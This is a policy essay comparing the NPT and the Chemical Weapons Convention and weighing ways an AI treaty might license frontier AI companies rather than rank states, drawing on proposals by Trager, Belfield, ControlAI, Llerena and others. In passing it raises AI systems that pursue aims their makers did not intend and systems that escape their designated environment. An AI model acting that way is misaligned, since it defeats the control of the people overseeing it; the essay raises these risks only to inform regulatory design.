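# Licensing Companies Instead of Ranking States in AI Treaty Proposals

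## Why arms treaties rank states while companies build frontier AI

A treaty is a written agreement between states, and it binds only the states that consent to it. These states, called state parties, owe their duties under the treaty to one another. Companies cannot join, but a state party may still have to answer for them, because many treaties oblige it to control what people and businesses do on its territory. It meets that duty by passing laws and punishing those who break them.

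Many advocates of an international agreement on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) take arms control as their model. Some would ban everyone from building the most capable systems. Others would let certain actors keep building them under supervision, which requires choosing those actors. One method is tiering, which sorts actors into classes with different permissions under one agreement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 sorts states this way, but the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 does not.

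### The NPT's two classes of state

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five states that qualify are the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other state party is a non-nuclear-weapon state, and the two classes have different duties.

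| Article | Nuclear-weapon states | Non-nuclear-weapon states |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Must not hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear-weapon state get them; no ban on keeping their own | Must not receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons |
| III | No duty to open their own nuclear activities to inspection | Must accept inspection of all nuclear material in peaceful use |
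| IV | Right to peaceful nuclear energy | The same right, so long as they keep to Article II |
| VI | Must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament | The same duty |
| VIII | Each can block an amendment | Only those on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at the time can block one |

The test depends on a past event, so a state's later conduct cannot raise or lower its rank. India exploded its first device in 1974, seven years too late to qualify, and could join the treaty only by giving up its weapons. Article X left the parties to decide, 25 years after the treaty took effect, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

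Article III also shows how a treaty among states can cover private companies. A non-nuclear-weapon state accepts inspection of all peaceful nuclear activity on its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere, whether a ministry or a utility company owns the reactor.

### The CWC's single class

Under the CWC, by contrast, every state party makes the same promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Article I General Obligations*). States that already owned such weapons also had to destroy them and the factories that had made them. Once a state had finished, its position was the same as that of a state that had never owned any.

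The United States was the last country to finish destroying its declared chemical weapons. On 7 July 2023 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, confirmed that the last munition from all declared stockpiles had been destroyed (OPCW, 2023). Inspectors can only verify the destruction of stocks that a government has admitted to or that somebody has found. Even so, all five states privileged by the NPT accepted a convention that gives them no special status. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, had counted 193 ratifications when it stopped updating its page in April 2026.

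The convention also reaches chemical companies. Article VII requires each state party to pass national law, according to the list of articles in OPCW's *Article I*, and that law applies the ban to private plants.

### The complaint of the have-nots

Indian officials have called the nuclear regime a form of "apartheid" since the late 1960s, according to Nautilus Institute's *Think Again*. The word reached a wide readership through *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh 1998), in which an adviser to India's prime minister defended the country's nuclear tests. Singh objected that the nuclear powers showed no sign of moving decisively towards a world without atomic danger, and that the regime legitimized the weapons of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council while everyone else was lectured on the virtues of disarmament.

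The strongest version of the complaint has a moral part and a contractual part. The moral part starts from the date in Article IX, which has nothing to do with how responsible a government is or how dangerous its neighbours are. If nuclear weapons are too terrible for one government to seek, it is hard to see why another may rely on them for its security. An essay on the website of the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, an American disarmament group, calls the attempt to hold both views unworkable.

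The contractual part concerns what the have-nots received for accepting the inequality. They gave up the bomb and opened their nuclear industries to inspection, and in return the five undertook in Article VI to negotiate towards disarmament. According to an opinion piece in InDepthNews, the International Court of Justice interpreted this in 1996 as a duty to achieve disarmament as well as negotiate it, and in 2000 the five gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. But Article VI has no deadline, and by agreeing to make the treaty permanent in 1995, the have-nots gave up their best chance to withhold something until the five kept their promise.

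Recent events support the complaint. The treaty's 2026 review conference closed on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that, as they revised the drafts, negotiators removed or weakened references to the urgency of disarmament, criticism of growing arsenals, and the principle that indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession. Kimball (2026) writes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that the five nuclear-weapon states insisted on removing any passage that would have committed them to start negotiations, and he argues that none of them can credibly claim to comply with Article VI. The New START treaty expired in February, leaving the American and Russian arsenals without agreed limits for the first time since 1972.

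The conference failed over the Iran war as well as disarmament. The United States wanted the final document to mention Iran's nuclear ambitions and refused to let it condemn the American and Israeli attacks on Iranian facilities. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the war and the five nuclear-weapon states' resistance to serious talks. But those five had already stripped the document of commitments, so it would not have satisfied the states without nuclear weapons even if everyone had signed it.

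India's record suggests that it objected to ranking states rather than to arms control in general. It stayed out of the NPT but joined the CWC, and had finished destroying its chemical weapons by 2009. The Permanent Mission of India to the UN (2022) praised the chemical convention as "unique, non-discriminatory", and in another statement offered it and the biological weapons convention as a model for abolishing nuclear weapons. This is decent evidence that a treaty is easier to accept when it puts all states in a single class, but India also had a nuclear-armed China on one border and Pakistan on another, and Singh cited both in making his case. A one-class nuclear treaty that left out either neighbour might have appealed to Delhi no more than the NPT did.

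### The usual defence of the treaty

Defenders of the NPT argue that it has limited the spread of nuclear weapons. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them now. NTI's *Risky Business* credits the treaty and the arrangements around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states.

It is less certain how much of that credit belongs to the two-class text itself. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, argues in the magazine Asterisk that most governments weighed the costs and benefits and decided against the bomb. In its early years, he writes, the treaty was "more signal than barrier". France and China stayed outside it, as did several other states with weapons programmes. He gives much of the credit to what came with the treaty or after it: American and Soviet protection for allies who gave up nuclear ambitions,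 controls on nuclear exports, the threat of sanctions or force, and above all a shared expectation that normal states do without the bomb.

A better argument for the treaty than the head count is that non-nuclear-weapon states make one another safer. A government that renounces the bomb is more secure if its neighbours renounce it too, whatever the five nuclear-weapon states do, and this is why whole regions have gone further and declared themselves nuclear-weapon-free. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* describes this as a logic of collective security among the non-nuclear states, but adds that the logic also assumed the five would be disarming meanwhile.

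An equal arrangement among states was not available either. After the Second World War the United States proposed international oversight of atomic energy, but the plan failed. Robichaud quotes the Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko, who was sure, looking back, that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb and that Stalin knew Truman would not give his up either. The states that drafted the NPT formalized an existing inequality and tried to keep the number of nuclear-armed states at five.

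Even if all of this is true, the complaint can still stand, since a rule may do a great deal of good and still place most of its burden on the people it ranks lowest. The complaint also hurts the treaty politically. The Nautilus Institute essay argues that India and Pakistan will not roll back their programmes without equity, and that many other countries will not go on supporting a system they see as unfair. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, made a similar point at the close of the 2026 conference, when she told the five nuclear-weapon states that they were wrong to assume others would keep their side of the treaty if the five did not keep theirs.

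### Where AI does not fit either model

The CWC avoids this dispute by putting all states in one class, which works because nobody keeps chemical weapons. A complete ban on building the most capable AI could do the same, but an agreement that let anyone continue would have to distinguish those who may build it from those who may not.

Article IX of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would be a poor guide to drawing a line for AI, because a state has either exploded a nuclear device or it hasn't. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that possessing even a crude bomb changes a country's standing at once, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually with performance. An AI agreement would therefore need a threshold of size, cost, computing power or capability above which a rule applies, and somebody would have to keep moving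 it as the technology improved. The article allows that a sudden breakthrough to superintelligence might create a nuclear-style divide, but treats that idea as unproven.

The larger difference is ownership. Nine governments held 12,241 nuclear warheads in January 2025, about 90 per cent of them American or Russian, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute count reported in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). A government that agrees to limit its arsenal makes a promise about its own property. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, said that governments own and operate nuclear weapons, perhaps all of them, while large private companies do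 most of the work in AI.

Companies became the main builders of frontier AI fairly recently. Universities released most machine-learning models in 2014. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models in 2022.

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI systems at or near the most capable level of the day. Its home state is the state whose law and government have most control over it. In October 2026 the leading frontier developers have two home states between them:

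- **United States:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.
- **China:** DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu.

Where to end such a list is a matter of judgement, and the answer can change within months. Google's main AI laboratory, DeepMind, is based in London, which gives the British government some power over it, but its parent company is American. None of the nine is a government laboratory.

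If a treaty ranked states, the United States and China would presumably be in the upper class, but the permission that came with that rank would have no effect until one of their companies used it. The rank would not settle which American company could train a given system, or what should happen if a capable developer emerged in Brazil or the Gulf. Governments would also be promising how their companies will behave, and they differ in how well they can keep that promise. Between 2020 and 2023, Beijing's crackdown on its technology companies wiped trillions of dollars off their value and left Alibaba split into six units. Just Security doubts that Washington or Brussels would bear such costs.

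Scher's own draft treaty has this problem. It would require countries to gather their AI chips into monitored facilities, starting from about eight Nvidia H100 processors, worth $200,000 to $300,000. He expects most of the owners to be companies and most companies to obey. But if China reported that it had told its citizens to hand in their chips, the United States would have no easy way to know whether they had done so. Scher hopes inspectors could check each country's domestic enforcement but concedes this would be hard.

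A treaty among states can work even when private companies own the industry, as the Chemical Weapons Convention shows. But the convention bars every company from owning a nerve-gas shell, so states don't have to decide which companies may have one. In AI, the product a company sells can also be the thing people fear. According to Scher, more powerful systems are also more dangerous, and Robichaud notes that safety researchers worry as much about a misaligned civilian system, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend, as about a military one. The NPT's offer of peaceful nuclear technology to all states that renounce nuclear weapons depends on being able to tell peaceful technology from weapons.

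According to Just Security, the structures of international organisations are ill-suited to the participation of private firms and often hostile to it. The article sees two remedies, letting companies take part or breaking them up. Licensing would do neither. A licence is revocable permission that a company must get before doing something otherwise forbidden, and the company can hold one without having any vote on the rules. An AI agreement that stops short of a total ban could therefore give permission to build the most capable systems to either states or companies, a choice the NPT's drafters never faced.

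## What an international licence for an AI company would be

Any licence can be described by who grants it, who holds it, what it permits, when it is required, and who can withdraw it. For example, a government agency grants a driving licence to a person. The licence permits driving on public roads, anyone who wants to drive there needs one, and the agency or a court can withdraw it. Versions of an international AI licence could all permit the same activity, such as training systems above a certain size, but differ greatly in who grants the licence and who can withdraw it.

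### Four forms of licence

| | Direct licence | Sponsored licence | National licence under treaty rules | Certification of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants it | An international body | An international body, if a state backs the application | A government, by standards the treaty has fixed | An international body |
| Who holds it | A company | A company | A company | A state |
| What it permits | Building AI above a threshold | Building AI above a threshold | Building AI above a threshold | Trade in AI products, and perhaps chips, with certified states |
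| What triggers the need | The company crosses the threshold | The company crosses the threshold | The company crosses the threshold | The state wants access to those markets |
| Who can withdraw it | The international body | The international body; the state can also end its backing | The government that granted it | The international body |

With a direct licence, an international body deals with the company itself. A sponsored licence also requires a state to back the company's application and answer for its conduct afterwards, as in deep-seabed mining.

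Governments would grant national licences under treaty rules. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from the campaign group ControlAI, gives an example of the domestic part. Its regulators would license the training of large models, and if a developer built a forbidden capability, they could revoke its licences, delete its systems and prosecute. A treaty would add common standards. Governments could also reserve the newest AI chips for companies that accept oversight, an idea in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

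*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an organisation that would certify states, and explicitly not companies or AI projects. Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains contained AI from an uncertified country, and might refuse to sell that country specialised chips. Companies would still need licences, but from their own governments.

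These forms draw the line between tiers in different places. A direct licence draws it between companies, and so does a sponsored licence, though a company needs a government's backing to apply. A national licence under treaty rules also separates licensed companies from unlicensed ones, and on paper every state has the same duties. But a government with no frontier developer has nobody to license, so in 2026 Washington and Beijing would make most of the decisions.

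Certification still divides states into classes. Companies hold the licences, but their access to foreign markets depends on whether their governments are certified. This ranking is more lenient than the NPT's fixed one because a state can earn certification by improving its regulation.

### Company, training run, model or data centre

A company's licence may cover much less than the whole company. Trager and colleagues sketched three licences that a certified state would have to require. They measured computing in operations, the single arithmetic steps a chip performs. A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it.

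- **Models:** a developer would need permission to build and deploy a model above a set amount of training compute, for example 10^24 operations, and would have to describe the data, hardware and training method beforehand.
- **Companies:** a developer that trains above a set amount of compute would have to show that its systems are secure and that it has followed the rules in the past.
- **Data centres:** an operator with more than about 1,000 data-centre-grade chips would need a licence, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies or for unlicensed projects.

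A licence for a training run ends when the run does. A model licence can also cover the model's release and later use. A data-centre licence may be held by a landlord who does no AI research. A company licence can set conditions on matters not tied to a particular model, such as how the company vets its staff, and a company that lost its licence would have to stop all its frontier projects.

Regulators usually use training compute to decide who needs a licence. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) describes several advantages of this measure, including that a developer can estimate it before training, outsiders can verify it afterwards, and a high enough threshold exempts universities and small companies. The advance estimate matters most for a licence, because a developer needs permission before training begins. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, would prefer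 to define frontier models by what they can do, which may well be closer to the danger. But a developer learns what a model can do only by building it, as a working group advising California's governor noted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

International proposals disagree on the compute threshold for regulating training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, four of which give figures. Three of those four would require licensing or monitoring, with thresholds that vary a thousandfold, from 10^22 to 10^25 operations. Verification is also weaker in practice than in principle. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the American, European and British approaches have all relied on figures that developers report themselves.

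### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued that the law should target the large companies building the most powerful AI systems, rather than particular models or uses. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, published their paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*.

Ball and Ramakrishnan first argue that training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering and does better the longer it runs. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed the same month. Training compute is also hard to count, because a regulator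 would have to decide whether to include the computing that produced artificial training data, or a run that failed and was restarted. Companies would have reason to stay just below the threshold, and officials would have to audit them to check whether they had.

Some dangers also don't come from any single model's properties. A company might guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, each under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, which American law regulates largely as institutions, rather than with drug makers, whose products need approval one by one. A failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky, whereas nothing a drug maker does after a pill ships makes that pill more dangerous.

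Others have reached a similar view for more practical reasons. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to examine a developer's practices as a whole, because a model can do harm without leaving the company. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) points out that two models may differ only by a little extra training, so separate rules for each would duplicate work.

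Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A developer might try to avoid the rule by dividing the spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already look past such arrangements in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that the split would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier.

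None of this is a case for licensing in particular. The two authors list possible duties, from publishing information to the site licences and constant inspection of nuclear power, without choosing between them. They were also writing about American law. Their trigger has one clear advantage for a treaty, because governments amend treaties slowly and the authors expect it to need changing less often than a compute threshold. But a foreign inspector may find it easier to count chips than to check a company's accounts.

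The main objection is that small companies can build dangerous systems too. The California working group called generic company thresholds "generally undesirable" and cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small organisation with an influential and potentially risky model. It added that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may be small by conventional measures such as head count, while a company threshold could cover huge firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

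Spending on AI is a better threshold for licensing than head count or total revenue. A billion-dollar threshold would cover a laboratory with a few hundred staff and leave out a supermarket chain with a chatbot. It would still miss a company that reached a dangerous capability cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating large companies would not be enough if models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, and they say they have no very good answer. They maintain that companies at the frontier would need their own rules even then. That is probably right, but a treaty that licensed only the biggest spenders would not bind anyone else.

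Moving to a compute threshold wouldn't solve this, because a cheap model may fall below that threshold too. One remedy is to require a licence from any company that crosses either threshold. Another, which Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends, is to use compute as a first filter, test every model above the threshold, and restrict only those found to be dangerous. The California group also thought compute works best as a filter. Neither remedy covers a developer that stays below every threshold.

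### How current law draws the line

Illinois sets thresholds for both computing and revenue. Its SB 315, enacted in 2026, calls anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations a frontier developer. A large frontier developer must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. California and New York use the same two figures, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), although New York also requires more than $100 million in computing costs. Illinois's emergency management agency will administer the Illinois law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's amended act (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)).

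The heavier duties apply only to companies that cross both thresholds, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final act, requires every frontier developer to publish a report when it releases a new model and to tell the state about serious incidents. Only a large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for an independent audit each year from 2028. A start-up funded by investors could therefore train a model as powerful as its rivals' and escape the audit because its revenue is too low. Counting affiliates' revenue prevents a rich parent company from getting the same exemption by putting its laboratory in a separate company.

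As more models pass the compute threshold, the revenue threshold may become the main test of which companies are covered. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that the number of models above 10^26 operations will rise from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The firm interprets the three states' laws as applying to any developer whose models people there can use, wherever it is based.

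One clause in the engrossed bill resembles a licence. No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. But the statement gives only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. Judged by the five questions, this is registration, because the clause gives the agency no power to judge whether the company is fit to build the model or to withdraw permission later.

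### One company under all four forms

Suppose a company called Calder has its headquarters in San Francisco, its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and a research subsidiary in London. It wants to train a model above the treaty's threshold, and all three countries have joined the treaty.

Under a direct licence, Calder applies to the international body, which can examine the whole group, including who makes decisions in San Francisco, how the subsidiary vets researchers in London, and who can enter the buildings in the Emirates. If the body withdraws the licence, all three governments have to stop Calder's frontier work on their territory. The Emirati government's role matters most, because the chips are in the Emirates. The US government can object, but it has no veto unless the treaty gives it one.

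The treaty would need a rule for which government sponsors Calder. The company's home state is the United States, but it might prefer to apply through its London subsidiary, or to set up an Emirati company if officials there asked fewer questions. The rule would therefore have to depend on who controls the company, not where it is registered. With the United States as sponsor, Washington could end Calder's permission by withdrawing its support, even if the international body had no complaint. Washington would also have to answer to other governments if somebody stole the model from a building in the Emirates.

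Under national licensing, an American agency would license Calder by the treaty's standards. Under a scheme like the one Trager and colleagues sketched, the data centres would need an Emirati licence too, and their operator would have to check that Calder had its American one. Britain might want to license the London laboratory. The treaty would have to specify whether one government's licence is valid everywhere or each government licenses the operations on its own territory. If the American agency proved lax, other governments could complain to Washington but could act against Calder only within their own borders.

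Under certification, the international body examines the three governments, not Calder. Suppose it certifies the United States and Britain but refuses the Emirates. Certified countries then turn away products containing the model that Calder trained in the Emirates, however careful Calder has been, and they may stop selling chips to the Emirates. Calder can move its training elsewhere or press the Emirati government to regulate better. The scheme relies on that kind of pressure, and it penalizes companies that did nothing wrong for one government's failings.

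### Hard cases

A licence for companies may not cover state-owned laboratories. The Illinois bill defines a person as an individual, a company or any other "nongovernmental organization", so a laboratory inside a ministry seems to fall outside it, and a state-owned corporation is harder to place. An international agreement could avoid this problem by licensing whoever trains the model. But a government would then sponsor its own laboratory, or license itself, which would remove the separate check that these forms of licence depend on. Under a direct licence, an outside body would still assess the laboratory, which is a good reason to expect governments to resist it.

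Military projects are harder still, because Trager and colleagues left out AI built under the direct authority of a state for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work. A model that an army buys off the shelf would need a licence, but one that the same company builds on the defence ministry's orders would not. A government could therefore get around a refusal by taking the project under military authority. Only a state with a frontier developer could make much use of this exemption, so it would bring back some of the ranking of states that company licences are supposed to remove.

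In a joint venture, it can be unclear whose revenue counts towards a size threshold. The Illinois bill includes joint ventures in its definition of a person and treats two persons as affiliates if one controls the other or the same owner controls both. If an American company and an Emirati fund each own half of a new laboratory, neither may control it, and then neither's revenue would count towards the $500 million. A regulator could still treat the partners as one person, because the definition also includes a "group of persons acting in concert". Under sponsorship, either government could claim to be the proper sponsor, and each could blame the other when something went wrong.

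Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, make withdrawing a licence less effective. A regulator can stop the developer from training another model but can't recall copies already downloaded. The licence therefore has to determine whether the developer may release the model. ControlAI's brief would also require a licence for those who build on a licensed model, with automatic approval if the changes add no significant capability. That could work for an identifiable business, but much less well for an anonymous user. The Illinois bill counts the original training run together with any later training that a developer "applies to a preceding foundation model". On one reading, a small firm that adapts somebody else's very large model might therefore count as a frontier developer.

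A developer that rents all its computing power is the easiest to license, provided that the rule doesn't depend on owning chips. The Illinois bill covers anyone who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model, which includes developers that rent, and a threshold based on spending would count the rent. Renting also makes a licence easier to enforce, because the operator of the machines can switch them off. A developer could split a training run among several operators to stay below a limit, but Trager and colleagues would have operators track and report frontier training, which should help regulators notice.

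### Why a treaty binds states, and what a direct licence would need

Since only states would be parties to the treaty, Calder would normally owe nothing under it. If Calder trains a forbidden model, the other governments have a claim against the United States for failing to prevent it, but only American law or the law of another country where Calder works can punish the company. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) notes that even organisations created by treaty typically have states as their members. Bodies founded without a treaty come under national law.

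States can agree to go further. The treaty that founded the International Criminal Court lets its judges try individuals, although not companies, and many investment treaties let foreign companies bring claims against governments. So no principle of international law rules out a direct licence, but it would take several steps:

1. States would have to create the international body by treaty and give it the power to grant, refuse and withdraw licences.
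2. Each state party would have to make it an offence in its own law to train above the threshold without the body's licence, and tell its courts and officials to act on the body's decisions. In Britain a treaty has no force in domestic law until Parliament legislates, and many American treaties need an act of Congress before courts will apply them.
3. The company would have to accept the licence's terms, including inspections and a tribunal for disputes. International organisations usually have immunity in national courts, so without a tribunal a company that lost its licence might have nowhere to appeal.

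A sponsored licence would need all of this, plus a rule on what the sponsor owes when its company breaks the terms. National licences need only an ordinary treaty, with each government passing its own law. Certification can work with less. Trager and colleagues argued that their organisation would need no special powers from a treaty, since its findings would take effect through the trade laws of the states that chose to use them.

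Even a direct licence would depend on governments for enforcement. If Calder lost its licence and kept training models, the international body could publish its decision and inform the state parties, but someone with authority in the Emirates would have to turn off the power.

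## What the published AI treaty proposals say about licensing companies

Since 2023, academics, campaign groups and the heads of one AI company have published outlines of an international AI agreement. Governments are not negotiating any of the texts described here. Most of the proposals would let some companies go on building frontier AI with permission, and almost all of those would have national governments grant that permission. The proposals differ more on the role of an international body, which might list the models that need a licence or audit the governments that issue licences.

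### Governments as the licensing authority

*Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (Llerena, 2023) takes its model from CITES, the treaty that controls trade in endangered species. Each CITES member sets up a Management Authority, which grants permits to import or export a protected animal or plant, and a Scientific Authority, which judges whether the trade would harm the species.

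Llerena proposes that every member of a new Global Organization for High-Risk AI set up a Scientific Authority and a Management Authority. Each state would outlaw certain high-risk models by default, and a developer could train or release one only with a licence. The Scientific Authority would assess how likely the model was to cause harm and how likely the developer was to follow global safety standards. The Management Authority would have to accept those findings when deciding whether to grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. Llerena would also like developers to bear the burden of proving that their models are safe.

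No number triggers this licence. Llerena thought that a legal definition of dangerous AI would probably cover too much. A draft of the EU's AI Act from November 2022 defined "general purpose AI system" so broadly that it included GPT-3, an OpenAI model of 2020 that he thought posed no threat to humanity's survival. He preferred the method of the UN drug treaties, which list substances in schedules according to their risk. His organisation would have at least two schedules for models and two for AI chips. Adding a model would go roughly like this:

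1. A government or one of the organisation's expert bodies reports the model to the secretariat.
2. The secretariat decides whom to tell. If the model could design biological weapons, it would inform only those who need to know, such as the developer and its home state.
3. A new World Artificial Intelligence Organization assesses the risk.
4. A commission of governments chooses the schedule. It can also make a provisional choice before the assessment is finished, which every member must follow.
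5. The decision takes permanent effect after about 90 days, and governments can appeal to the UN's Economic and Social Council.

International officials would therefore decide which models need a licence, and national officials would decide which companies get one.

The drug treaties can list a substance because somebody has already made it. Llerena wants licences to cover training as well as release, so the commission would have to schedule frontier models before anyone had built them, by describing how developers would make them or what they might do. He warned against relying heavily on capabilities, because people are poor judges of what an AI system can do. But a developer would need exact descriptions to know whether to apply, and writing them would again depend on that judgement.

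American law might be another obstacle. Llerena noted that a ban on releasing large general-purpose models without a licence could face a free-speech challenge. A federal appeals court held in 1999 that encryption source code was protected speech, although it later withdrew the opinion.

Countries without a frontier developer would take part in the organisation's assembly and appoint the same two authorities as other countries. Llerena suggests a fund to help low-income countries pay for their experts, modelled on the one that helps developing countries follow the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. A state that failed to control its companies could be taken to court or arbitration, or lose its rights in the organisation.

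Under ControlAI's proposal, a company that wanted to train a model with more than 10^25 operations would apply to its national regulator for a licence, with a plan for reducing the risks and a procedure for shutting the system down. Cloud providers and data centres capable of more than 10^17 operations per second would need a compute licence, and would have to track their hardware and check who their customers were.

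About a hundred Nvidia H100 chips reach 10^17 operations per second and, running continuously, would need more than three years to complete 10^25 operations. The compute licence would therefore cover data centres far too small to train a frontier model on their own, which would make it harder to hide a large run by spreading it among small operators. It would also cover many businesses that have nothing to do with frontier AI. Trager and colleagues' example threshold of 1,000 chips would exempt most of those businesses.

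ControlAI would also bar every company, licensed or not, from building a system that surpasses human intelligence at general tasks or one that can escape its designated environment. It would ban AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems, which is a broad ban because developers already use AI to write software. These prohibitions would apply below the computing thresholds too.

The ControlAI brief proposes national regulators, which governments would create by giving legal powers to their existing AI safety institutes. *A Narrow Path*, a longer plan in three phases, covers the campaign's international proposals. The first phase is meant to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would then have to maintain that halt despite rivalry between governments, while scientists worked out how to build powerful AI that people can control.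 The brief includes no fund for poorer countries and no scheme for sharing technology, so a country without a developer would gain mainly protection from other countries' companies.

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, described a more gradual route in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. At first, companies would notify their government before a large training run. Later they would also have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually a regulator might have to approve each run in advance, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. At release, the regulator could demand more tests or stronger safeguards. Belfield used the threshold of 10^26 operations that several governments had adopted or drafted, and expected it to rise.

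Belfield's plan combines national licences with certification of states. An International AI Agency would set common standards and check that governments and companies followed them. A Secure Chips Agreement would stop any state without a certified regulatory system from importing the most advanced chips. A company would need its government's approval to train, and its government would need the agency's approval to import the chips. Belfield thinks chips are a good point of control because many steps in making them depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear exporters' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

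One of his starting points was an executive order by President Biden, in force when he wrote in September 2024, that required American developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The state laws that now use the same figure require developers to file reports but not to get approval.

The plan also depends on frontier training runs staying very large. Belfield expected that by 2030 a single run could need 2 × 10^29 operations, tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, about as much as the largest nuclear plants produce. Regulators would then have only five to ten large companies to watch. He accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if adding computing power stopped producing better models, if algorithms improved sharply, or if developers learned to train across scattered sites.

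The last institution Belfield proposes would leave little to license, because the United States and its allies would form a partnership with companies, train frontier systems at secure sites, and gradually absorb the remaining projects. He thinks this would be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to technology giants or single governments. But the partnership would rank states by their alliance with Washington, and agreements with adversaries would come only in its final phase.

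### Why some authors would certify governments

Trager and colleagues considered having an international body inspect companies but decided against it as the normal arrangement, mostly because of secrecy. To judge whether a frontier system is safe, an inspector would probably have to see how the developer trained it, including its algorithms and data preparation methods. The international body's staff might pass those secrets on, or hackers might copy them from its computers. Trager and colleagues also say that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. If the home state's regulator inspects the company instead, the secrets stay in that country.

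They also wanted a quick response to violations. The IAEA refers serious violations to the UN Security Council, where the great powers argue over them, while a national regulator could act against a company at once. The IAEA is also a weak precedent because the NPT exempts the nuclear-weapon states from inspection, whereas an AI agency would have to inspect the countries that are furthest ahead.

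Secrets would remain a problem even if the organisation only audited governments. Suppose a developer found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computation. A threshold of 10^24 operations would then miss systems it was meant to cover, and the organisation would have to know about the discovery to correct the threshold. The developer's home state might not want to disclose it. Trager and colleagues suggest that the state could recommend a new standard without giving the technical reason, much as governments share intelligence with the IAEA without revealing their sources, though they concede that this would be less persuasive.

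The proposed organisation would inspect companies only when the government responsible for them asked. A small country might ask because it had too few experts to regulate a developer, or computer security too weak to protect the developer's files. The organisation would do the technical work and the government would impose any penalties. To explain why outside inspection helps, the paper quotes Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared his inspectors to those of an elevator company and said that an owner's own certificate might not have the same credibility. That comparison counts against the rest of the design, because the United States and China would inspect their own companies and other countries would have to trust the certificates.

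Certification is enforced through trade restrictions. Normally a government that punishes a violator bears the burden while everyone else shares the benefit, so few governments volunteer to do it. Trager and colleagues offer a stricter version in which a state must write the trade restrictions into its own law to be certified. The penalties would then apply unless governments agreed to change the rules. They acknowledge that this needs more political will at the start, and that if one of the largest markets left, others might follow.

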